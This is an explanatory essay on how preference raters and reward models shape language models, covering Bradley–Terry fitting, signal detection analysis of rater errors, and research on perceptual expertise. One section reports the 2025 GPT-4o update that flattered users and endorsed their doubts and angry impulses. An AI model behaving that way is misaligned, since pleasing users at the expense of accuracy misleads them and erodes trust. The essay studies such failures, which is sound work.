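# Rater Expertise and the Ability to Tell Good Model Outputs from Subtly Flawed Ones

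## Preference raters, reward models and flaws that are hard to see

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it a broad command of language and facts, but predicting text is a different task from answering a question well. Nobody can write down a formula that picks out good answers, so developers ask people, called raters, to judge model outputs for training or evaluation. Training a model to produce outputs that people's judgements favour is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

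Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it usually takes less skill to see which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and RLHF works because of this. The advantage shrinks when an output contains a subtle flaw, a defect that matters to quality but leaves the output looking sound to someone without the relevant knowledge or practice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

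### How developers collect a preference pair

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, which is a question or request a user might type. The model produces two different outputs for it, and a rater reads both and picks the better one. The two outputs, labeled with the rater's choice, form a preference pair.

Rating interfaces often let raters record more than a simple choice. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters conversed with the model and marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one output to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for ties. The developers then reduced the eight points to two before training the reward model, and Lambert notes that others have done the same. This reduction would give the same label to an answer preferred for slightly better phrasing as to one preferred because the other answer contained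 a dangerous error.

That label also doesn't guarantee that the preferred output is correct, since both outputs may be wrong. Raters follow detailed written instructions, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that they also work under time pressure and with ambiguous cases, and that two reasonable people may disagree. The work is also expensive. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with the buyer discarding a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

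### From labels to a score

Human raters cannot score every output a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model on preference pairs to score outputs instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to add one layer to a copy of the language model so that it takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number.

No rater ever supplied such a number. Raters only made choices, and the developers need some rule that connects choices to scores. The most common rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

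P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r_A−r_B)))

Here r_A is the score of output A, r_B is the score of output B, and exp is the exponential function. P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater shown both outputs will choose A. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A's score is one point higher, and about 95% if it is three points higher. Adding ten points to every score would leave every probability unchanged because only the difference between scores matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

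Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If A currently leads B by two points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the program adjusts the network to narrow the gap. It repeats this over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward. Because one network scores every output, an adjustment made for one pair also shifts the scores of similar outputs, which is how a reward model can score text that no rater has seen.

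It helps to look at what happens when many people judge the same pair. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap that fits best is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points. Had 95 chosen A, it would be about 2.9. The votes are the only evidence going into this calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the point in a parenthesis: training fits the reward model to human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. (What rater mistakes do to the fitted scores is the subject of a later section.)

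In the last step, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the standard version, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. The reward model, and therefore the labels it was trained on, determines the direction of the change.

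### Who supplies the judgements

Users supply some preference ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI believes the new signal contributed to this, in combination with other changes. Before launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later and called the launch decision wrong.

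Paid workers supply many more preference judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic also told Stanford CRFM that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors, according to CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

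Some paid raters are specialists. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that buyers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Specialists also evaluate finished models, which takes the same kind of judgement as rating outputs for training. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on work tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks. Experts then compared the resulting work in pairs without knowing who or what had produced it.

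Developers increasingly automate the judging of model outputs. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, attributes this to the need for feedback that scales and describes two substitutes for human raters. One is a language model prompted or trained to act as a judge. The other is a reward that a program can verify, for instance by checking the final answer to a math problem. Verifiable rewards need no rater, but much of what people ask of a model can't be checked this way, so a person or a model still has to judge the output.

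Outsiders do not know how the leading companies mix these sources, as Lambert says of the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Anthropic received no credit for disclosing its main sources of human data or the instructions it gives to the people who produce it. This matters because the choice of judge determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, as *From Approximation to Emergence* observes. If none of the judges can see a difference between two answers, the reward model cannot learn that difference from their labels.

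### Two answers about a confidence interval

A user might read that people on a diet lost an average of 3 kilograms, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5, and ask a chatbot what the interval means. The model produces two answers. One is fluent, with a short heading and the key phrase in bold, and says there is a 95% chance that the true average loss lies between 1 and 5 kilograms. The other is plainer and a little awkward, and says that if researchers ran the study many times and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

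Only the plainer answer is correct. A confidence interval belongs to frequentist statistics, in which the true value is fixed and chance enters through the sample. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many samples. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a particular interval, once computed, either contains the true value or does not. If two sound studies of the same diet produced intervals that did not overlap, say 1 to 5 and 6 to 9, the true value could not have a 95% chance of lying in each. A Bayesian credible interval does support the fluent answer's reading, but it requires added assumptions about which values were plausible before the study began.

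A statistician who knows this can tell the two answers apart in seconds by checking whether the 95% describes the method or this one interval. The heading and smooth prose don't affect that check. Someone who has never learned the distinction has no reason to check for it, and both answers mention 95%, an interval and a true value, so both sound like statistics. The fluent answer even has an advantage, because it tells the user what they wanted to know.

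Surveys suggest that the mistaken reading looks sound to most people who see it, including many researchers. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, asked psychology students and researchers to mark six statements about a confidence interval as true or false. All six were false, and one was almost word for word the fluent answer's claim. Among 442 first-year students who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, 58% accepted that statement, as did 50% of master's students and 59% of researchers. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements, and people who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of confidence intervals with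 more than 5,700 participants in total, and likewise found that more senior people did not consistently give better answers.

Given these results, "expert rater" should mean someone who has shown they can separate better from worse outputs in a given domain. A credential is only a proxy for this. A research post in psychology is a poor proxy on questions about confidence intervals, and being a statistician doesn't guarantee correct answers to related questions. In one study that Lytsy and colleagues include, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about what a statistically significant result establishes.

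García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, question whether the surveys measured a mistake. They argue that a knowledgeable person could take the disputed statement to mean that 95% of the assertions this method generates are true, so this one has a 0.95 probability of being among the true ones. They compare an interval to a ticket in a raffle whose draw never takes place. Lytsy and colleagues reject this reading because it still attaches a probability to a fixed quantity after the data have been collected. If people accepted the statement because they read it this way, acceptance should rise with expertise, but *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to other critics of the survey, reports that it does not rise with self-rated expertise. The example therefore holds under the standard definition,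 though a few specialists would defend a carefully worded version of the fluent answer.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also repeated the survey with two added statements that they considered correct, and this version bears more closely on raters. Their 313 first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements at nearly the same rate, about 65% of the time, so they apparently could not tell the two kinds apart. Master's students leaned towards the correct statements, but their result is more open to argument because one of the added statements was the disputed raffle-ticket reading.

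None of these surveys had people choose between two answers, as raters do. Someone who accepts both readings when shown them separately must still pick one when shown them together. If a rater without the relevant expertise picks the fluent answer, fitting the reward model to that label raises the fluent answer's score relative to the plain one's, just as it would if a statistician had made the choice. But the rater may have seen no difference in substance and guessed, noticed the difference and mistaken the wrong reading for the right one, or simply wanted an answer that was easier to read. The label doesn't record which of these happened.

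## Failing to see a difference, misjudging it, and preferring something else

A rater who picks a fluent but flawed answer about confidence intervals over a correct one may have missed the difference, misjudged it, or preferred the easier prose. They may also have had no view until they were asked to choose, and made one up on the spot. These causes call for different remedies. For example, teaching raters statistics would not help when they already know which answer is correct but prefer the other one.

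### Sensitivity in a forced choice

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell similar things apart, treats every judgement as noisy. A rater who read the same answer on two days would form a slightly different impression of its quality each time. The standard model assumes that these impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both outputs in a pair, and that the better output's curve has a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the rater's noise.

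A rater making a forced choice picks whichever output left the better impression. They get it wrong when noise happens to lift the flawed output above the sound one. The gap between the two impressions averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because both impressions contribute noise. This gives:

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A rater with a d′ of 2 picks the better output about 92% of the time. With a d′ of 1 the figure is about 76%, and *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives the same figure for someone with no bias towards either position. With a d′ of 0.3 it is about 58%, and it would take a few hundred judgements to be confident that such a rater was doing better than guessing (a d′ of zero).

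Sensitivity depends on the kind of flaw as well as on the rater. A statistician could have a d′ above 2 on the confidence-interval pair and close to zero on a pair about contract law.

### How accuracy falls below 50%

Failing to see a flaw can lower a rater's accuracy to 50% but no further. If a rater is wrong more often than right over many judgements, something must be making them favour the flawed output.

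A surface cue can do this. Suppose that a rater's impression of quality also rises with fluency, and that the flawed output is the more fluent one. Call the extra push it receives b, in the same units as d′. The size of b depends on how much weight the rater gives to fluency and on how much more fluent the flawed output is. The formula becomes:

proportion correct = Φ((d′ − b)/√2)

If b is 1, a rater with a d′ of 2 drops from 92% accuracy to 76%, and a rater with a d′ of 0.3 drops from 58% to 31%. Both raters like smooth prose equally, but only the first is sensitive enough to the flaw to still choose correctly more often than not.

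When the sound output is the more fluent one, the cue helps, and the less sensitive rater gets 82% right. If the sound output is more fluent in half of a dataset's pairs and the flawed output in the other half, that rater's overall accuracy is about 57%, almost what it would be without the cue. A developer looking only at the overall figure would conclude that the rater was close to guessing, even though fluency determined most of the choices. The developer can discover this only by splitting the pairs according to which output is more fluent.

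A rater can also see the relevant difference clearly but have a false belief about which output it makes better. Someone with a d′ of 2, who can perceive the difference as well as an expert, would be right only 8% of the time if they always interpreted it in reverse.

A rater may also favour the option on the left or the one on the right. A rater with a d′ of 0.3 and a push of 1 towards the left would choose correctly 82% of the time when the better output is on the left and 31% of the time when it is on the right. These figures are the same as for fluency, but the developer can cancel the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders, whereas swapping the fluency of two answers would mean rewriting them. With the orders balanced, a position bias cannot bring average accuracy below 50%.

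Judgements about who wrote a text show these patterns in practice, and they have the advantage of a known right answer. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. All the answers were correct, so mistakes couldn't give the author away. For GPT-5's answers, a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typos and length identified the source with about 92% accuracy. The information was therefore there, but the 1,920 participants, who made one judgement each, picked up little of it. Their d′ was 0.77 when the task was to pick the AI's answer and 0.27 when it was to pick the human's. (Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ without the √2 adjustment, so their values run somewhat higher than the formula above would give for the same accuracy.)

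The older GPT-4 got the difference backwards in one of two tasks comparing its own answers with human ones. Its answers tended to be longer. When asked to find the AI's answer, it correctly favoured the longer one (d′ = 0.79), but it also favoured the longer one when asked to find the human's answer (d′ = −1.11). A negative d′ means that the judge responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4 also leaned towards the first answer, but Zhao and colleagues balanced the order and measured that lean separately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether language models' d′ stays the same when their bias is deliberately shifted, either by reordering the answer options or by telling them what share of the texts is AI-written.

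People also misjudge differences. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and judged which was easier to read and which a human had written. People who received no feedback were right 55% of the time. They tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, and their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher on pairs where this was true. Several were consistently wrong, and the group's accuracy was below 50% when it reported the highest confidence, whereas guessing would have produced about 50% at every confidence level. Another group, which learned the right answer after each pair, reached 65% and was usually right when most confident. It improved within 20 pairs, which suggests that part of the error without feedback came from a mistaken belief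 about differences that people could already see.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), non-expert readers identified the author of a poem correctly 46.6% of the time. This is slightly below chance, but the study collected more than 16,000 judgements, far too many for bad luck to explain the shortfall.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

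Signal detection theory assumes that the rater is trying to judge something and has some impression of it. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Asked the same political question months later, many give an answer unrelated to their first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain many responses of this kind. They sort responses into four types:

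- Non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- Constructed preferences, which the rater assembles from whatever stands out at the time.
- Measurement artifacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.
- Genuine preferences, which may still be only partly formed.

Their first test used PRISM, a dataset in which some raters happened to score an identical prompt and response more than once. They examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

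These proportions describe only raters who had contradicted themselves, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally. The sorting also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. One rater scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game) 89 and later 15, and Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a non-attitude. But a rater who cared about accuracy and didn't know the rules of geocaching could give the same scores. Repeated ratings alone can't distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who can't tell whether the answer is right.

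The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts were included in which each pair contained the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

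Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing the less consistent raters would change the pooled labels. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, and divided this by how much the same person's scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation behind this figure, described in an appendix, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with using all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with only the consistent raters and for 11 with only the inconsistent ones. The appendix doesn't give the total needed to relate these counts to the 18.6%.

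The result shows that the choice of raters can change many labels, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in danger. A security specialist who rates one hacking question as harmless and another as severe will have more variable scores within that theme than someone who finds every mention of hacking alarming. The measure would count the specialist as less consistent, so the filter could remove some of the most discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers could not use raters' backgrounds to screen for it in advance.

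Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions the assumption that preferences are "method-independent", meaning that different raters, wordings and settings would yield interchangeable judgements. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the name Lucifer, but was then shown the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

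This is good evidence that a rater's stated reasons may not be what drove the choice, but weaker evidence that the choice itself was arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some of their explanations still drew on the response they had originally chosen. Wu also did not have participants judge the same pairs again under different conditions, which would be necessary to learn how many labels depend on the method.

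The wording of a question can affect judgements of fact as well as preferences. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues slightly changed the wording of items, such as by asking how much people "like" an answer or how much they "prefer" it, and about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores. Participants in *Beyond pass or fail* did noticeably better when asked which answer in a pair came from the AI than when asked which came from a person, even though every pair had one of each, so answering one question also answered the other.

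### Reliability, validity and a test for each cause

Reliability is how consistent judgements are across raters or repeated ratings, and validity is how well they measure the intended quality. Developers can check reliability by giving the same pair of outputs to several raters, but to check validity they need some independent knowledge of which output is better. This makes it tempting to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

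High agreement between raters rules out guessing, but it is as compatible with a shared error as with accuracy. If two raters judge a pair independently and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two raters who are right 92% of the time agree on about 85% of pairs. So do two raters who are right 8% of the time, because they usually make the same mistake. Two raters who guess agree on 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this limit on their own tests. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will still mislead a developer who meant something else by the word.

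A third check is to ask raters to look for the flaw. In the running example, a developer could ask people who chose the fluent answer whether either answer misdescribes what the 95% refers to. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause over many pairs like this one, in which the flawed answer is more fluent.

| Why the rater chose the fluent answer | Accuracy | Agreement between raters | When asked to look for the flaw |
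|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the answers apart, and guesses | About 50% | About 50% | Does not find it |
| Cannot tell them apart, and goes by fluency | Below 50% | Often high | Does not find it |
| Sees the difference and misreads it | Below 50% | High if others share the belief | Points to the right sentence, but calls the plain answer wrong |
| Sees it correctly and values readability more | Below 50% | High if others share the taste | Finds it and keeps the same choice |
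| Has no settled preference | Near 50%, or moves with the wording | Low, and the same rater's choices may not repeat | May find it, and may then change the choice |

Three rows have accuracy below 50% and may have high agreement, so only the last column distinguishes them. A developer who collected only labels could not tell whether the raters needed to learn some statistics, needed to unlearn a false rule, or had fully understood the answers.

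Asking people to look for a flaw tells them that there may be one, and some will report flaws everywhere, so the check has to include sound outputs. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives an example in which people accept 20 of 25 acceptable sentences (80%) and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones (40%). Converting these rates to positions on the bell curve and subtracting gives a d′ of about 1.1. A developer can do the same with the rates at which raters report flaws in flawed and in sound outputs. By this calculation, the first-year students in García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's survey had a d′ near zero and tended to agree.

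Those students probably belong in the first two rows of the table. Many of the researchers in Hoekstra and colleagues' survey who accepted the fluent answer's claim may belong in the third, since they had presumably studied confidence intervals and learned the wrong rule. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody asked the participants to compare the two readings and explain the difference.

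### Whether a lay preference can be an error

Someone might object that a lay rater's preference can't be wrong. Companies build chatbots mostly for non-experts, and if those people prefer the fluent answer, then it is the better product. On this view, the statistician's label just reflects a different taste that few customers share.

This is right for some qualities. If readers want a shorter answer, a warmer tone or an everyday example instead of a definition, a specialist has no authority to overrule them. Experts can overvalue precision that nobody else needs. In creative writing, it is often hard to tell a matter of taste from an error. A later section compares how readers with and without writing degrees judged the same texts.

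The objection is weaker when a preference depends on a belief about the facts. The user in the running example asked what a confidence interval means, so if they choose the fluent answer because they think it is true, they have failed to get what they wanted. A reasonable test is whether the person would keep their choice after learning about the flaw. If so, the choice reflects taste; otherwise, it was a mistake by their own standards, regardless of what the expert prefers.

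*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* reports both a preference and a misjudgment. In one experiment, readers rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty, and they can't be wrong about what they enjoyed. In the other, readers were wrong about who wrote the poems, and were more likely to attribute the AI's poems to humans than the poems humans had written. The study suggests that the two results are connected, since readers may have mistaken the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. A reader who learned to follow a difficult poem might come to like it more, or might still prefer the simple one.

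There is some evidence that immediate preferences differ from later ones. *RLHS* (2025), which used language models to supply the training feedback, compares models trained on immediate reactions with models trained on feedback that takes simulated later consequences into account. Training on immediate reactions produced higher satisfaction at the time, but the models trained with later consequences in view scored better on ratings made in hindsight and on how well their recommendations served the user. Users similarly liked the flattering GPT‑4o update in tests before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so the company had only its expert testers' "subjective flags" to weigh against the favourable numbers. That case is a less clear test of the objection, because OpenAI, and not necessarily the users who had liked the update, decided that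 the preference had been a poor guide.

The objection also depends on the rater being the customer. Paid raters mostly judge answers to questions that other people asked, and they won't have to act on them. A rater who likes a confident reply about drug doses won't be harmed if it is wrong. Some flaws also harm people who are neither raters nor users, as when a programmer happily accepts code with a security hole that exposes someone else's data.

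Even for a factual flaw, the right label can depend on who is asking. A user who only wants to know whether the diet seems to work might not care about the confidence interval correction, since both answers give a plausible loss of between 1 and 5 kilograms. For that user, choosing the readable answer is a matter of taste, but a student revising for a statistics exam would have good reason to switch to the correct one.

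## How experts learn to see differences, and whether flaws in text are learned the same way

A statistician can tell in seconds which of two answers about a confidence interval is wrong, while a rater who has never studied statistics could read both for ten minutes and notice only differences in the prose. Psychologists have studied gaps like this mostly with things people see, taste or hear, such as birds, X-rays, wine and speech. Their research on perceptual learning, a lasting improvement in the ability to notice differences that comes from experience, explains well how experts come to see what others miss. It is less clear how far this explanation applies to text, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

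### Four ways that experience changes perception

Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, sorts the research into four mechanisms. One is attention weighting, in which people learn to pay more attention to the features that matter for a task and less to those that don't. In an earlier experiment by Goldstone, people learned to sort colours by saturation (how vivid the colour is), with brightness irrelevant to the task. Afterwards they were better at telling apart colours that differed in saturation. This kind of change isn't entirely voluntary. After people have spent a long time searching for a particular letter, it keeps catching their attention even when a new task requires them to ignore it.

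In imprinting, repeated exposure leaves a person with something like a stored copy of all or part of a thing. After several hours of practice at judging the number of dots in a pattern, people took no longer with 11 dots than with 6, but only if the dots were arranged as in practice. They had apparently stopped counting and begun to recognise the patterns. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when the case resembles one they have seen before, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease. The resemblance helps when similar-looking cases share a diagnosis, but it could mislead a doctor when they don't.

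Differentiation is learning to distinguish things that once seemed identical. Parents learn to tell their identical twins from each other, and some wine experts can distinguish the upper half of a bottle of Madeira from the lower half by taste. Experience can also help people judge separately qualities that others confuse. In experiments, art students and vision scientists are sometimes better than other adults at attending to a colour's hue while ignoring its brightness. An editor who can judge an argument separately from its prose may have learned a similar skill, although the experiments tested colours, not prose.

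Unitization works the other way, by joining parts that regularly occur together into a single unit. In the standard example, written words, a fluent reader recognises a common word more easily than a string of letters that isn't a word, but enough repetition can give a made-up string the same advantage. Goldstone sees no conflict between unitization and differentiation, because differentiation separates parts that vary independently or differ in importance.

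People who have learned in these ways often say that they just see the answer. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* gives a reason not to take this literally. When experimenters asked readers whether the next word they saw named a flower, many said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They had evidently turned the letters into sounds before getting to the meaning, even though most people feel that they take in a word whole. An expert rater who says an answer "just looks wrong" may likewise be relying on particular details without knowing which ones.

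### Dog experts, bird experts and the basic level

The same pet can be called a beagle, a dog or an animal. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that one level in such a hierarchy, which they called the basic level, comes most naturally to people. In this example it is "dog", the most general level at which members still look alike and share many features. Beagles and poodles have roughly the same shape, but dogs and beetles do not. People usually name a picture at the basic level, and they are quicker to confirm that it shows a dog than an animal (the superordinate level) or a beagle (the subordinate level).

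An airplane mechanic who took part in that research gave answers about airplanes that were quite unlike everyone else's. Rosch and colleagues suggested that the basic level might differ for experts. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this in *Object Categories and Expertise* with three experiments, each involving 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts who had spent at least ten years in their field. All participants were tested on both dogs and birds, so each was an expert in one domain and a novice in the other, and general differences in intelligence or education can't explain the results.

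In the first experiment, participants had two minutes per category to list the characteristics of animals, of dogs and birds, and of particular kinds such as beagles and robins. Tanaka and Taylor counted only the new features at each level, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not again for "robin". Outside their own field, people listed many more new features for the basic level ("bird" or "dog") than for the subordinate level ("robin" or "beagle"), but within it they listed almost as many for the subordinate level as for the basic level. Bird and dog experts had also learned to notice different things. For particular species, bird experts listed more behaviour, such as where the bird lives and how it feeds, than novices did (about five items against three), whereas dog experts listed more body parts.

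In the second experiment, dog and bird experts named pictures as quickly as they could. Eight pictures of dogs and birds were mixed in with 78 pictures of other things. The experts used the specific name for 57% of the pictures from their own field and 21% of those from the other one. Within their own field, bird experts used specific names for 74% of the pictures, compared with 40% for dog experts. Tanaka and Taylor think this is because bird-watching consists largely of identifying species, while dog experts tend to work with only one or two breeds, which they train, groom or breed.

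In the third experiment, participants read a category name, saw a picture two and a half seconds later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that they took to confirm a correct match.

| Who judged what | Subordinate (e.g. "beagle") | Basic (e.g. "dog") | Superordinate ("animal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
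| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

Outside their field, people took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm the specific name than the basic one. Within their field, the difference was only about 20 milliseconds, and dog experts confirmed the specific name faster. They also made fewer mistakes confirming specific names, 2% against 10%.

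Tanaka and Taylor argue that "beagle" becomes as accessible as "dog" to a dog expert, but does not become the basic level. "Dog" is still the most general level at which the animals share a shape, and experts can see this as well as anyone. In *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) reconcile this view with the view that the basic level shifts with expertise. They distinguish a "structural" basic level, which depends on how things in the world look, from a "psychological" one, which depends on the observer's experience and purposes.

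When Tanaka and Taylor questioned participants after the naming experiment, they could give the specific name for nearly all the pictures from the field they didn't know. They had called a robin a bird even though they could tell it from a sparrow. The experiment therefore shows a difference in what people notice unprompted more than in what they can distinguish. Raters also mostly work unprompted. Nobody tells them to check whether the 95% describes the method or the interval, so someone who could find the flaw if asked may never look for it.

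### What radiologists pick up in a glance

Radiology resembles rating more than bird-watching does, because a radiologist looks for a defect that may or may not be there. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which expert radiologists identified subtle abnormalities in mammograms and chest X-rays after seeing the images for only a quarter of a second. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports an experiment in which images appeared for a fifth of a second. The position of a nodule (a small lump) drew radiologists' attention, but not other people's, even though it was irrelevant to the task. When the task was to detect nodules, the radiologists found 64% of them and the others found 49%.

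More time doesn't close the gap between experts and untrained people. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists and untrained people judged mammograms either after half a second or with no time limit. Only the radiologists did better than chance, and they did so in both conditions. A developer who gave unqualified raters twice as long per pair of outputs might likewise see no improvement, at least for flaws the raters don't know how to recognise.

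Experts can learn something from a brief look at an image even when it shows no definite abnormality. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) briefly showed 23 radiologists mammograms that included earlier images of women who later developed cancer. Doctors had reported these images as normal at the time, but the radiologists' impressions still gave some indication of which women would develop the disease.

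This signal is faint, however. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same images on two occasions. Agreement between readers was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and none of the 39 agreed with their own earlier impressions well enough to reach 0.75, the study's standard for good reliability. Experts also make many mistakes when they can look without a time limit. Waite and colleagues put the error rate at about a third for images that contain an abnormality, and say it has not improved in seventy years.

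Experience matters most when the abnormality is hard to see. Waite and colleagues describe a study of CT scans in which junior trainees detected high-contrast lesions about as well as senior radiologists and did worse only on low-contrast ones. If raters follow the same pattern, almost anyone can judge a pair of answers when one is obviously bad, and an expert's time is better spent on pairs with subtle flaws.

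Radiologists' advantage also seems to be confined to radiology. They were no better than other people at finding Waldo, the character hidden in the crowd scenes of a children's book series. Kelly, Rainford and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images*, tested 20 clinicians, from interns to consultants, in groups that differed in how well they could spot a collapsed lung on an X-ray. According to Waite and colleagues, the groups performed alike when they searched maps for hospitals and looked for the odd shape in a set. With 20 people and six images, the study could have missed a small difference, but *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review, concludes from a wide range of findings that this expertise is specific to its domain. Some tasks other than search may be exceptions. Wincza, Hartley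 and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, report that people trained to read medical images are harder to fool with illusions.

### The argument from perceptual expertise

These findings suggest an argument about raters, which runs as follows.

1. People learn fine distinctions by working through many cases that belong to known categories, with feedback on their answers.
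2. Most raters haven't had this practice with the outputs they judge.
3. Flaws in outputs form categories of the same sort as species of bird or signs of disease.
4. So these raters will fail to separate outputs that experts separate.

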